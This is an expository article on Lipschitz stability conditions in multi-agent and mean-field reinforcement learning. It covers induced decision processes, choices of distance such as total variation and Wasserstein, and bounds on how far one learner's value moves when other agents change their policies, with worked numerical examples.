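# How other agents' policy changes affect one learner: Lipschitz stability conditions in mean-field and multi-agent reinforcement learning

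## What changes for one learner when the other agents change?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several such agents in one environment, such as vehicles on a road network, bidders in an auction or players in a video game. What one agent earns depends on what the others do, and usually the others are learning too. A behaviour that once earned a high reward can therefore earn a low one later, even if neither the agent nor the rules of the environment have changed.

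Lipschitz stability conditions are inequalities that bound how much one agent's expected reward, or its next adjustment, can change when the other agents' behaviour changes by a given amount. If the bounds are small enough, agents learning together provably settle on stable behaviour. If they are large, the agents may keep reacting to each other indefinitely. Researchers use such conditions for games among a few individual agents and for mean-field games, in which a very large crowd replaces the individual opponents.

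### A single learner

The standard model of one learner is the Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′, a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35.

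A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value V(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. Its Q-value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor of three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. For an agent in the middle cell that always heads right, the value V satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V = 0.976. This is a Bellman equation, in which V appears on both sides because a failed step leaves the agent in the same cell one step later. The Q-value of stepping left first, and heading right from then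 on, is only 0.79.

### Several learners in one environment

The corresponding model for several agents is the stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in *Stochastic Games* (1953). It was the first general dynamic model of a game (Solan and Vieille, *Stochastic games*, 2015). Each agent i now has its own actions and reward function rᵢ. At every step, all agents see the state and choose actions simultaneously. Their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state, so agent i's value depends on every agent's policy.

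Suppose that every agent except i keeps its policy. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the others and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that they choose them in state s. Averaging over those choices gives agent i a reward and a transition probability that mention only its own action:

r̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over all a₋ᵢ. These two functions, together with the original states, agent i's own actions and the same γ, form an ordinary Markov decision process, called the induced decision process of agent i. Its optimal policies are exactly agent i's best responses, the policies that earn the most against these opponents. When every agent plays a best response to the others, their policies form a Nash equilibrium.

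The reduction is exact, and it also holds when opponents have some memory. If the others react only to the current state, agent i loses nothing by doing the same. If they all react to the last K steps, *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) shows that a K-step memory is enough for agent i as well. More generally, the opponents' memories become part of the state, and an agent that cannot see them faces a decision problem with a partly hidden state.

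The reduction does not cover an opponent that learns. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021), which builds a learning algorithm on the same averaging, notes that the averaged process is well defined only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Any change in π₋ᵢ changes the weights in both sums, so agent i faces a different process.

A two-state game, also from Garrido-Merchán, illustrates how much this can matter. A row agent and a column agent have two actions each, the state alternates between 0 and 1 whatever they do, and γ = 0.9. In state 0, the row agent's reward is 1 if both choose the same action number and −1 otherwise. In state 1, its first action gives a reward of 0 if the column agent chooses its first action and 3 if the column agent chooses its second. Its second action gives 2 and −1 in the same two cases. The column agent initially chooses its first action with probability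 0.25 in both states, and later with probability 0.75. Because the actions don't affect the transitions, the two induced processes differ only in their rewards.

| State | Row agent's action | Reward, column at 0.25 | Reward, column at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | first | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | second | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | first | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | second | −0.25 | 1.25 |

The row agent's best response to the earlier column agent is to play its second action in state 0 and its first in state 1, which has a value of 13.29 from state 0. Against the later column agent, the value of this policy falls to 0.92, the lowest of any policy. The best response is now to play the first action in state 0 and the second in state 1, with a value of 8.55. The change can affect randomised policies much less. For example, the value of playing the first action with probability 0.8 in both states falls only from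 6.71 to 5.61.

### The moving target

This is usually called non-stationarity. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls it the key challenge of the field, because the agent has to learn a best response and "the learning target moves" when the others adapt. An agent's expected return can change even when its own policy and the environment stay fixed, as the row agent's losses illustrate and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states in general terms.

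The other agents' policy changes depend on the policies everyone is currently using, because each agent updates from recent experience and those policies shape that experience. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes joint training as a Markov chain in which each state is the set of all agents' policies, and the current set determines the probabilities of the next. An agent's own update therefore affects what its opponents will do later, which changes the decision process the agent itself will face.

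Convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms assume an unchanging process, so they do not apply when the other agents change. The overview *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that independent learners, which treat the other agents as part of a stationary environment, may fail to converge but sometimes perform well enough in practice. Non-stationarity alone does not easily explain this mixed record, since the environment is non-stationary in nearly every run in which several agents learn. The size of the changes and how strongly they affect the learner ought to matter.

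### Lipschitz constants and contractions

A Lipschitz constant measures that strength. A function has Lipschitz constant K if the distance between two outputs is never more than K times the distance between the inputs. The smallest such K is the largest ratio of output change to input change. In the two-state game, the reward for the row agent's first action in state 1 is 3(1 − q), where q is the probability of the column agent's first action. Its Lipschitz constant in q is 3, so the move from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the reward by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The constant depends on how distance is measured. If the distance is the sum of the changes in both action probabilities, the same move has a distance of 1 and the constant is 1.5.

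A contraction is a map from a space to itself with a Lipschitz constant below 1, so it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem states that a contraction on a complete space, roughly one with no points missing, leaves exactly one point unchanged, and that applying the map repeatedly converges to that point from any start. For example, repeatedly applying x → 0.5x + 1 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on from 10, and 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on from 0, with both sequences approaching 2.

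Single-agent theory rests on the theorem that the Bellman optimality operator is a contraction with constant γ, when distance means the largest difference over states. The operator updates a guess at the optimal values by computing, for each action in a state, the reward plus γ times the guessed value of the next state, and keeping the best result. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their results for any one action differ by at most γd, because the rewards are the same for both, and choosing the best action cannot widen the gap. At γ = 0.9, 22 updates shrink any initial error to less than a tenth of its size.

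Each induced process has its own Bellman operator, which is a contraction. In joint learning, the fixed point shifts while the learner is still approaching it. In the two-state game, the optimal value at state 0 goes from 13.29 to 8.55 when the column agent changes policy. Banach's theorem gives convergence within each process, but bounding the distance between the fixed points requires the Lipschitz constants of rewards and transitions with respect to the other agents' behaviour.

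### Very many agents

With thousands of agents, the others' behaviour consists of thousands of policies, and the sums over a₋ᵢ become too large to compute. Mean-field games, which Huang and colleagues (2006) and Lasry and Lions (2007) introduced independently, avoid this by assuming that the agents are interchangeable. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2023) state the two parts of this assumption in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*. The game is symmetric, meaning that all agents have the same rewards and transitions. It is also anonymous, meaning that an agent's reward and next state depend on its own state, its own action and the share of agents in each state, but not on which agents those are.

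As the number of agents grows without limit, the shares become a population distribution μ, and a single agent's weight in it falls to zero. One representative agent then plays against μ, with reward R(s, a, μ) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, μ). Each fixed μ gives an induced decision process, as each fixed π₋ᵢ did before. In some versions of the model, μ covers actions as well as states. *Learning Mean-Field Games* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an advertising auction, where other bidders' bids affect what a bidder wins and pays.

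A mean-field equilibrium is a pair (π, μ) that meets two conditions. Optimality requires that no policy earn more than π in the process that μ induces. Consistency requires that a population in which everybody follows π have the distribution μ. For a population that no longer changes over time, consistency reads

μ(s) = Σ μ(s′) π(a′ | s′) P(s | s′, a′, μ),

summed over all s′ and a′: the agents arriving in each state exactly replace those that were there. In games with a start and an end, μ is instead a sequence of distributions, one for each time step, and the policy must reproduce the whole sequence. Neither condition is enough alone. An agent can respond perfectly to a crowd that its own policy, adopted by everybody, would never produce.

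In this setting the influence of the others passes through one argument, μ, and two constants govern its direct effect. Yardim and colleagues assume that

|R(s, a, μ) − R(s′, a′, μ′)| ≤ L_μ‖μ − μ′‖₁ + L_s d(s, s′) + L_a d(a, a′)

‖P(· | s, a, μ) − P(· | s′, a′, μ′)‖₁ ≤ K_μ‖μ − μ′‖₁ + K_s d(s, s′) + K_a d(a, a′)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and d is 0 for identical states or actions and 1 for different ones. L_μ and K_μ measure how strongly the population affects an agent's rewards and transitions. If both are zero, the other agents have no effect and the agent's environment stays fixed. The other four constants measure the effect of the agent's own state and action. L_s and L_a never need to exceed 1 because rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1. K_s and K_a never need to exceed 2, the greatest possible ‖·‖₁ distance between two probability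 distributions.

### A crowding game

In *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cui and Koeppl (2021) use a mean-field game small enough to solve in one's head. All agents start in a central state C. Each chooses left or right and moves there with certainty, then receives a penalty equal to the share of agents on the same side. The game ends there, with no discounting.

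The only equilibrium population is an even split. If 60 per cent of agents went left, the penalty would be 0.6 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so every optimal policy would go right, and the population would not be 60 per cent left. At 50 per cent, both penalties are 0.5, so any policy is optimal, including a coin flip, which splits the population evenly. Because all agents share one policy, the equilibrium policy must be a coin flip. If the policy were "always left", everyone would be on the left, where the penalty is 1, while the right would have no penalty. If the split starts uneven and agents keep responding optimally to the previous population, they all move back and forth between the two sides.

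### From one change to the next

The crowding game has all the links by which one change leads to another. Suppose that the agents alter their policies. The population these policies produce alters with them. A new population means new rewards and transitions for each agent, and therefore new Q-values. Each learner then acts on its Q-values, either by jumping to a best response or by taking a small step along the gradient, the direction in which its expected reward rises fastest. Since every agent is a learner, the result is another change of policies:

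others' policies → population → values → gradient or best response → policies

In a game with only a few agents, there is no population step, and the other agents' policies affect a learner's values directly. If every link has a Lipschitz constant, the constants multiply. In the mean-field case, suppose the constants are 2 from policies to population, 0.5 from population to values, and 0.8 from values back to policies. The full loop then has a constant of at most 0.8, so a change of 0.1 in everyone's policy shrinks to at most 0.08 after one loop and 0.064 after two. Because 0.8 is below 1, the loop is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem applies to the agents' joint learning as it does to one agent's values.

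## How is a change in behaviour measured, and why use the Wasserstein distance?

Policies determine the population, the population determines the values, and the values determine new policies. The Lipschitz constants of these maps can be multiplied only if each map's output is measured with the same distance as the next map's input.

A change in a population is measured as the distance between two probability distributions. For a change in policy, papers usually compare the two policies' action distributions in each state and take the largest distance, so a big change in one rarely visited state counts as a big policy change.

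### Total variation, ℓ1 and KL divergence

The total variation distance between two distributions μ and ν is

TV(μ, ν) = max |μ(A) − ν(A)| = ½ Σ |μ(x) − ν(x)|

The maximum is over all sets A of outcomes, and the sum is over all single outcomes x. Total variation lies between 0 and 1. Without the factor of ½, the sum is the ℓ1 distance ‖μ − ν‖₁, which lies between 0 and 2. In the crowding game, a 60–40 split has a total variation distance of 0.1 and an ℓ1 distance of 0.2 from an even split.

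Equivalently, the total variation between μ and ν is the lowest probability that X ≠ Y over all joint distributions in which X has distribution μ and Y has distribution ν. For example, only 10 per cent of the agents have to change sides to turn the even split into the 60–40 split.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is KL(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(x) log(μ(x)/ν(x)). It is not a true distance, because swapping μ and ν changes it, and it is infinite if μ gives some probability to an outcome that ν rules out. Pinsker's inequality relates it to total variation:

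2 · TV(μ, ν)² ≤ KL(μ‖ν)

For the 60–40 split against the even one, the left side is 0.0200 and the right side is 0.0201. The gap can be much wider. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, compare two distributions with the uniform distribution on ten outcomes. One gives 0.6 to a single outcome and 0.1 to each of four others, and the other gives 0.2 to each of the same five. Both have a total variation distance of 0.5 from uniform, but their KL divergences from it are 1.075 and 0.693.

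KL divergence is convenient for games with several named opponents because it adds up over independent choices. Suppose ten opponents each move from a coin flip to a 60–40 preference. The divergence of their joint behaviour after the move from their joint behaviour before it is 10 × 0.0201 = 0.201, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by 0.32. The exact distance is 0.26. Adding up the ten separate total variation distances gives a bound of 1, which is useless because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

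### The Wasserstein distances

None of these quantities depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose all agents in one population are at position 0 on a line, and all agents in another are at 0.01. The populations have no position in common, so their total variation distance is 1, their ℓ1 distance is 2 and their KL divergence is infinite. All three values would be the same if the second population were at 1,000.

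The Wasserstein distances include the length of the move. A coupling of μ and ν is a joint distribution of X and Y in which X has distribution μ and Y has distribution ν. It amounts to a plan for moving probability mass from one to the other. With d as the distance between outcomes, and the minimum taken over all couplings,

W1(μ, ν) = min E[d(X, Y)]

W2(μ, ν) = min √E[d(X, Y)²]

For the populations at 0 and 0.01, the only transport plan moves everybody by 0.01, so W1 and W2 are both 0.01. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) makes the same comparison for a learned model of an environment. The environment randomly adds or subtracts c₁ from the state, while the model adds or subtracts c₂. When c₁ and c₂ differ, the KL divergence between their predictions is infinite and the total variation is 1, but W1 is |c₁ − c₂|.

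W1 and W2 differ when a few agents move a long way. If 1 per cent of a population moves by a distance of 1 and the rest stay put, W1 is 0.01 and W2 is √0.01 = 0.1. W1 never exceeds W2, and *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives a general inequality that implies W2² ≤ D · W1, where D is the greatest distance between any two outcomes. In this example, both sides equal 0.01 if D = 1.

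On an unbounded space, a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small W1. Madras and Sezer (2010), in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence*, put probability 1/n at position n and the rest at 0. As n grows, the total variation distance from a point mass at 0 falls towards zero, but W1 stays at n × 1/n = 1.

### Duality and value functions

W1 suits reinforcement learning because of a theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

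W1(μ, ν) = max |E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]|, over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1

Half of it has a short proof. Take any f with Lipschitz constant K and any coupling of μ and ν. Then

|E_μ[f] − E_ν[f]| = |E[f(X) − f(Y)]| ≤ E|f(X) − f(Y)| ≤ K · E[d(X, Y)]

The left side does not depend on the coupling, so the inequality holds for the coupling with the smallest mean distance. The expectation of f therefore changes by at most K · W1(μ, ν). Some f reaches this limit, though this is harder to prove, so no smaller multiple of W1 bounds the change for every function with Lipschitz constant K.

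When other agents' behaviour changes an agent's transition probabilities, its Q-values change through the expected value of the next state. Suppose the value function V rises linearly from 0 at position 0 to 10 at position 1, and the others' change moves the next state from 0 to 0.01. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new next-state distributions is 0.01 and the Lipschitz constant of V is 10, so the expected value changes by at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is the actual change. The corresponding bound for total variation is the range of V times the total variation distance. That distance is 1 because the two distributions don't overlap, so the bound is 10 × 1 = 10. A full value bound must also allow for changes in the rewards and in V itself.

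The W1 bound depends on V having a moderate slope. If V rose all the way from 0 to 10 between states 0 and 0.01, as it might at the edge of a cliff, K would be 1,000 and the two bounds would agree. The total variation bound only requires V to be bounded. One can also measure a change in transitions by how much it changes the expected value of the particular function of interest. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) uses both this measure and W1. It describes the first as tighter and better suited to statistics, and W1 as easier to interpret.

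### Finite games, conversions and factors of two

Many papers on finite games use the discrete metric, in which any two different states are at distance 1. The mean distance E[d(X, Y)] is then the probability that X and Y differ, and its minimum over couplings is the total variation distance (TV). W1 therefore equals TV, or half the ℓ1 distance, as *Performance Improvement Bounds for Lipschitz Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out. Under this metric, a Wasserstein theorem about a finite game is an ℓ1 theorem. W2 equals √TV, because squaring a distance of 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged.

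With any other metric on a finite set, Gibbs and Su give

d_min · TV ≤ W1 ≤ D · TV

where d_min is the smallest distance between two different states. For 101 positions spaced evenly from 0 to 1, d_min is 0.01 and D is 1, so TV can be up to 100 times W1. This matters when constants from different papers enter the same loop. Suppose that one link has a constant of 0.5 with its output in W1, and the next has a constant of 0.5 with its input in TV. Their combined constant can be as high as 0.5 × 100 × 0.5 = 25, not 0.25.

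Factors of two are a more common source of error. Gibbs and Su define total variation as half the ℓ1 distance but warn that some authors use twice that value. The constants L_μ, K_μ and K_a convert in different ways:

| Constant | Input | Output | Value if ℓ1 becomes TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_μ | population | reward | 2L_μ |
| K_μ | population | next-state distribution | K_μ |
| K_a | own action | next-state distribution | K_a/2 |

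In the crowding game, raising the share on the left from 50 to 60 per cent raises the penalty there by 0.1. This change is 0.2 in ℓ1 and 0.1 in TV, so L_μ is 0.5 in ℓ1 and 1 in TV. The same factor of two explains the K_a/2 in Yardim and colleagues, where a policy change of ‖π − π′‖₁ changes the next population by at most (K_a/2)‖π − π′‖₁. An ℓ1 change of 0.2 in a policy moves only 0.1 of the probability between actions, and each unit moved changes the next-state distribution by at most K_a.

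### Lipschitz transition kernels

A transition kernel is the function that gives the distribution of the next state for each current state and action. Its Lipschitz condition in the state can use either distance:

W1(P(· | s, a), P(· | s′, a)) ≤ κ · d(s, s′)

‖P(· | s, a) − P(· | s′, a)‖₁ ≤ K · d(s, s′)

A deterministic move on a line, from x to x + a, satisfies the first condition but not the second. Two agents at x and x′ that take the same action stay |x − x′| apart, so κ = 1. Their next-state distributions are point masses at different positions, so the ℓ1 distance between them is 2 however close the agents are. The ratio of this distance to the agents' separation is 200 at a separation of 0.01 and grows without bound as the separation shrinks, so no finite K works.

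The same happens when the population influences the move. Suppose an agent's next position is x plus half the population's average position. By duality, the average has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in W1, so the kernel's constant with respect to the population is 0.5. In ℓ1, the kernel again has no finite constant. If a share ε of the population moves, the population distribution changes by at most 2ε, but the agent's next-state distribution changes by 2 whenever the average shifts.

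*Ambiguity Tube MPC* (2022), a paper on controlling uncertain systems, proves that the next-state distribution is Lipschitz in the feedback law (the rule that turns a state into a control) under the Wasserstein distance. It also gives an example where this fails under total variation.

The ℓ1 condition can hold when moves include random noise. *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) notes that a continuous move plus noise with a continuous density gives a kernel that is continuous in total variation. For the move x + a with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the ℓ1 constant is about 0.8/σ. It is 8 at σ = 0.1 and grows without limit as σ shrinks, whereas κ remains 1 because the same random draw can be applied to both agents, shifting them equally.

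If V has Lipschitz constant K_V and the transition kernel is W1-Lipschitz with constant κ, duality implies that the expected value of V at the next state has a Lipschitz constant of at most K_V · κ in the current state, as Asadi and colleagues prove. Each Bellman update therefore multiplies the Lipschitz constant of V by at most γκ and adds that of the reward. The constant stays bounded over repeated updates if γκ < 1, a condition that *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) assumes for decision processes that change over time.

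Ordinary environments can fail to meet this condition. Asadi and colleagues describe a grid in which a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. If distance is measured in horizontal and vertical steps, their bound on κ is 2, because an obstacle can block one of two neighbouring agents while the other moves on. At γ = 0.9, the bound on γκ is 1.8, which does not guarantee the condition.

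### How close a sample of agents is to the population

Mean-field theory replaces the distribution of N agents with a continuous population distribution, so the distance between the two distributions matters. Total variation is uninformative here because it equals 1 for every N. The N agents occupy at most N points, and a continuous distribution gives those points probability zero.

In W1, the distance shrinks at a known rate. Let μ_N be the distribution of N independent draws from μ, where a state has d coordinates. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that, if extreme values are rare enough, the expected W1 distance between μ_N and μ is at most a constant times

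- N^(−1/2) for d = 1
- N^(−1/2) · log(1 + N) for d = 2
- N^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3.

The rate depends on the dimension d because N agents cover a space more sparsely as d grows. A d-dimensional unit cube can be divided into about N small cubes with sides of length about N^(−1/d). If N agents are drawn uniformly from the unit cube, a sizeable share of the small cubes will probably contain none. A fixed part of the probability in each empty cube must then travel a distance of order N^(−1/d) to reach an agent. Fournier and Guillin use this argument to show that the rate cannot be improved in general.

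*Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives bounds with explicit constants. The table lists them for any population in a cube of side 1, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The last column is the number of agents needed to bring the bound down to 0.1.

| Coordinates per state | Bound on expected W1 | Bound at N = 10,000 | Agents for a bound of 0.1 |
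|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42/N^(1/2) | 0.024 | 590 |
| 2 | (0.73 log N + 1)/N^(1/2) | 0.077 | 5,300 |
| 3 | 3.72/N^(1/3) | 0.17 | 51,500 |
| 5 | 2.09/N^(1/5) | 0.33 | 4 million |
| 9 | 1.82/N^(1/9) | 0.65 | 220 billion |

These are worst cases, and the distance can be much smaller when the population is concentrated on a few points or a low-dimensional surface. On a finite set of |S| states, the expected ℓ1 distance is at most √(|S|/N) in any dimension. With 100 states and 10,000 agents, that bound is 0.1. If the states form a grid with 10 values per coordinate, the bound still grows with the dimension d, because |S| = 10^d.

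W2 can converge more slowly than W1 as the number of agents N grows. If 10,000 agents in the crowding game flip coins to choose between two sides a distance of 1 apart, the expected W1 distance from an even split is about 0.004, but the expected W2 distance is about 0.06. When the distribution is on two separate points, as it is here, W2 shrinks only as N^(−1/4).

All these rates assume independent draws. Agents in a game may start independently, but their states become dependent once they respond to one another. Fournier and Guillin extend their results to Markov chains and to one system of interacting particles, but a general game needs a separate proof.

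### Distances in the mean-field literature

*A General Framework for Learning Mean-Field Games* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2020) uses W1 to compare populations over state-action pairs and to compare policies state by state. When the action set is finite, the paper's Lipschitz constant from policies to the next population has the smallest distance between two actions in its denominator, so the constant grows as the actions get closer together. *Value Iteration Algorithm for Mean-field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2019) also uses W1, which lets it cover continuous state spaces. Yardim and colleagues work with finite sets and use the discrete metric and ℓ1.

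The continuous-time literature mostly uses W2, because agents there usually follow stochastic differential equations, for which mean squared differences are easiest to control. Since W1 never exceeds W2, any function of the population that is Lipschitz in W1 is also Lipschitz in W2, with the same constant.

A reward that is Lipschitz in W2 need not be Lipschitz in W1, as a small game in Guo and colleagues' framework illustrates. Each agent is in state 0 or 1, and part of its reward is minus the W2 distance between the population and a target distribution. If the population and target have shares p and q in state 1, that distance is √|p − q|. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in W2, but its slope in W1 grows without bound as p approaches q. The definition of W2 printed in the paper omits the square root, which would make the penalty |p − q|, with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in W1.

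## How far can one learner's value move?

When the other agents change their behaviour, a learner's value function changes from V to V′. Let D be the largest difference |V(s) − V′(s)| over all states. Any stability argument needs an upper bound on D in terms of how much the others change. The form of this bound depends on whether the others are modelled as a few named agents or as a population distribution.

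### A few named opponents

Suppose that the learner's rewards lie between 0 and R, that the learner keeps its own policy, and that the others' joint policy changes by a total variation distance of at most δ in every state. Define

G(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) V(s′)

with the sum over next states s′. G is the learner's expected return if the agents choose these actions now and all follow the old policies afterwards. Averaging G over the old policies gives V(s). For V′(s), both the averaging weights and the next-state values are new, so

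V(s) − V′(s) = (E_old[G] − E_new[G]) + γ E_new[V(s′) − V′(s′)]

No discounted sum of rewards exceeds R/(1−γ), so G lies between 0 and R/(1−γ). Changing the weights by a total variation distance of δ moves the average of such a function by at most δR/(1−γ). The next-state values differ by at most D. Therefore

D ≤ Rδ/(1−γ) + γD

D ≤ Rδ/(1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) is the most that a single changed action can reduce the learner's value, since it can lower every later reward. The other factor appears because the other agents' new policy can change an action at every step.

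The same bound holds for optimal values, when the learner switches to a new best response. For each of the learner's actions, the old and new optimal Q-values satisfy the inequality above, so their maximums over actions differ by no more than the same bound.

If each opponent j changes its policy by δⱼ, the joint change δ is at most the sum of the δⱼ. This is because each opponent's old and new actions can be drawn together so that they differ with probability δⱼ. The joint action differs only if at least one opponent's action does, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the δⱼ.

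With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ten opponents that each change their policy by 0.01, the joint change is at most 0.1, so the bound is 0.1/0.01 = 10. No policy can have a value above 10, so the bound gives no information. This happens whenever δ reaches 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, a single opponent that changes its policy by 0.01 is enough.

### Which part of the bound is real?

Small policy changes by ten opponents can together cut a learner's value by about half. Suppose the learner receives 1 per step until some opponent pulls a lever, and 0 from that step on. At first nobody ever pulls it, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the learner's value is 10. Then each of the ten opponents starts to pull it independently with probability 0.01 per step. The probability that none of them pulls it in a given step is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so the new value satisfies V′ = 0.904 × (1 + 0.9V′), which gives V′ ≈ 4.86, a loss of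 5.14.

The rest of the bound comes from the proof. The inequality is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced to measure how wrong an agent's value estimates can be when its model of the environment is wrong. If the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R and its transition probabilities by at most ε_T in ℓ1 distance, the value of any policy is off by at most

ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

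for rewards between 0 and 1. A learner whose opponents have changed is in the position of a planner with an outdated model. Its induced process has ε_R = δ and ε_T = 2δ, and with these the lemma gives δ/(1−γ)² again. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats this squared dependence on the horizon as a major problem for methods that learn a model.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found where the slack is. The recursion for D adds a fresh error of δ at every step, as if there were always undisturbed probability left to disturb. In the lever game, though, nobody can ruin the same future twice. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the old and new state distributions instead, which after t steps is still at least (1−δ)ᵗ. Their bound, with ε_R = δ and ε_T = 2δ, simplifies to

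D ≤ δ/((1−γ)(1−γ+γδ))

The lever game attains the bound because it is their worst-case example with opponents in place of model error. For γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Joint change δ | δ/(1−γ)² | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 9.09 |

For small changes, the simulation lemma's linear bound nearly matches the tight bound, and Lobel and Parr show that it is the best possible linear bound near zero. The linear bound becomes loose for large changes and long horizons. In an undiscounted game of 100 steps, a joint change of 0.01 gives a linear bound of 50.5 and a tight bound of 37.2.

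"Tight" here means that no smaller bound holds for every game with the same δ, γ and R. Knowing more about a particular game can give a much smaller bound. In the two-state game between a row agent and a column agent, the rewards range from −1 to 3, so R = 4, and the column agent's policy changes by δ = 0.5. The tight bound is 36.4, but the agents' actions do not affect the transitions, so only the reward error remains and the bound drops to Rδ/(1−γ) = 20. The learner's value actually falls by 12.37, from 13.29 to 0.92.

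A learner that keeps its old policy after the change can end up as much as 2D below its new best response, because the old policy may be worth up to D less than before and some other policy up to D more. So if every agent in a Nash equilibrium drifts a little, each one's policy is still within 2D of a best response to the others.

### The constant in DICE

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind for Q-values in *DICE*, a paper on coordinating several language models. Their rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, and their constant is 2R_max/(1−γ)², which equals R/(1−γ)² because the rewards span 2R_max. They prove the bound by running the old and new games side by side with shared randomness. At each step the joint actions differ with probability at most δ, so by step m the two runs have separated with probability at most (m+1)δ. The expected rewards at that step then differ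 by at most 2R_max(m+1)δ, and the discounted sum of these differences gives the constant.

That proof is in the appendix, but the main text prints a smaller constant, (2−γ)R_max/(1−γ)², which the lever game shows is too small. Suppose the learner receives 1 per step before anyone pulls the lever and −1 afterwards, with γ = 0.9 and one opponent whose probability of pulling it rises from 0 to 0.001. The learner's value then falls by 0.198, from 10 to about 9.80. The appendix's constant is 200, which bounds the loss at 0.2, while the main text's is 110, which bounds it at 0.11. The paper uses the constant to work out how random the agents' policies must be for the equilibrium to be unique, so the smaller figure would understate the required randomness by a factor of 1.8.

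Xie and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that replaces the worst-case δ with an average. Instead of taking the maximum in the recursion for V − V′, one can unroll it along the states the learner visits. The bound becomes Rδ̄/(1−γ)², where δ̄ is the average policy change over those states, with later visits discounted. Suppose the opponents' policies change by 0.5 in only one state, which accounts for 1 per cent of discounted visits. Then δ̄ = 0.005 and the bound is 0.5, compared with 50 for the worst-case version.

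Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, keep even more of the local detail. They compare the optimal Q-values of two tasks by solving a Bellman equation in which the difference between the tasks at each state and action replaces the reward, so a difference in a state the agent cannot reach has no effect. However, their measure weights each change in transition probability by the value of the next state, which can exaggerate the difference. If every state is worth 10, changing where the agent goes next does not affect its value. With a discount factor of 0.9, an ℓ1 change of 0.2 still adds 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.8 to the measured difference.

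### A population of opponents

In a mean-field game, let the population distribution change from μ to ν, with Δ = ‖μ − ν‖₁, and let V_μ and V_ν be the learner's optimal values against each. For any state and action,

|Q_μ(s, a) − Q_ν(s, a)| ≤ |R(s, a, μ) − R(s, a, ν)| + γ |Σ (P_μ − P_ν) V_μ(s′)| + γ Σ P_ν |V_μ(s′) − V_ν(s′)|

where P_μ and P_ν are the probabilities of s′ under each population. The reward difference is at most L_μΔ, and the last sum is at most D. In the middle sum, subtracting a constant from V_μ changes nothing, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Let S be the spread of V_μ, its highest value minus its lowest. After subtracting the midpoint, no value is further than S/2 from zero, so the sum is at most (S/2)K_μΔ. Putting the three together,

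D ≤ L_μΔ + γK_μSΔ/2 + γD

D ≤ (L_μ + γK_μS/2)/(1−γ) · Δ

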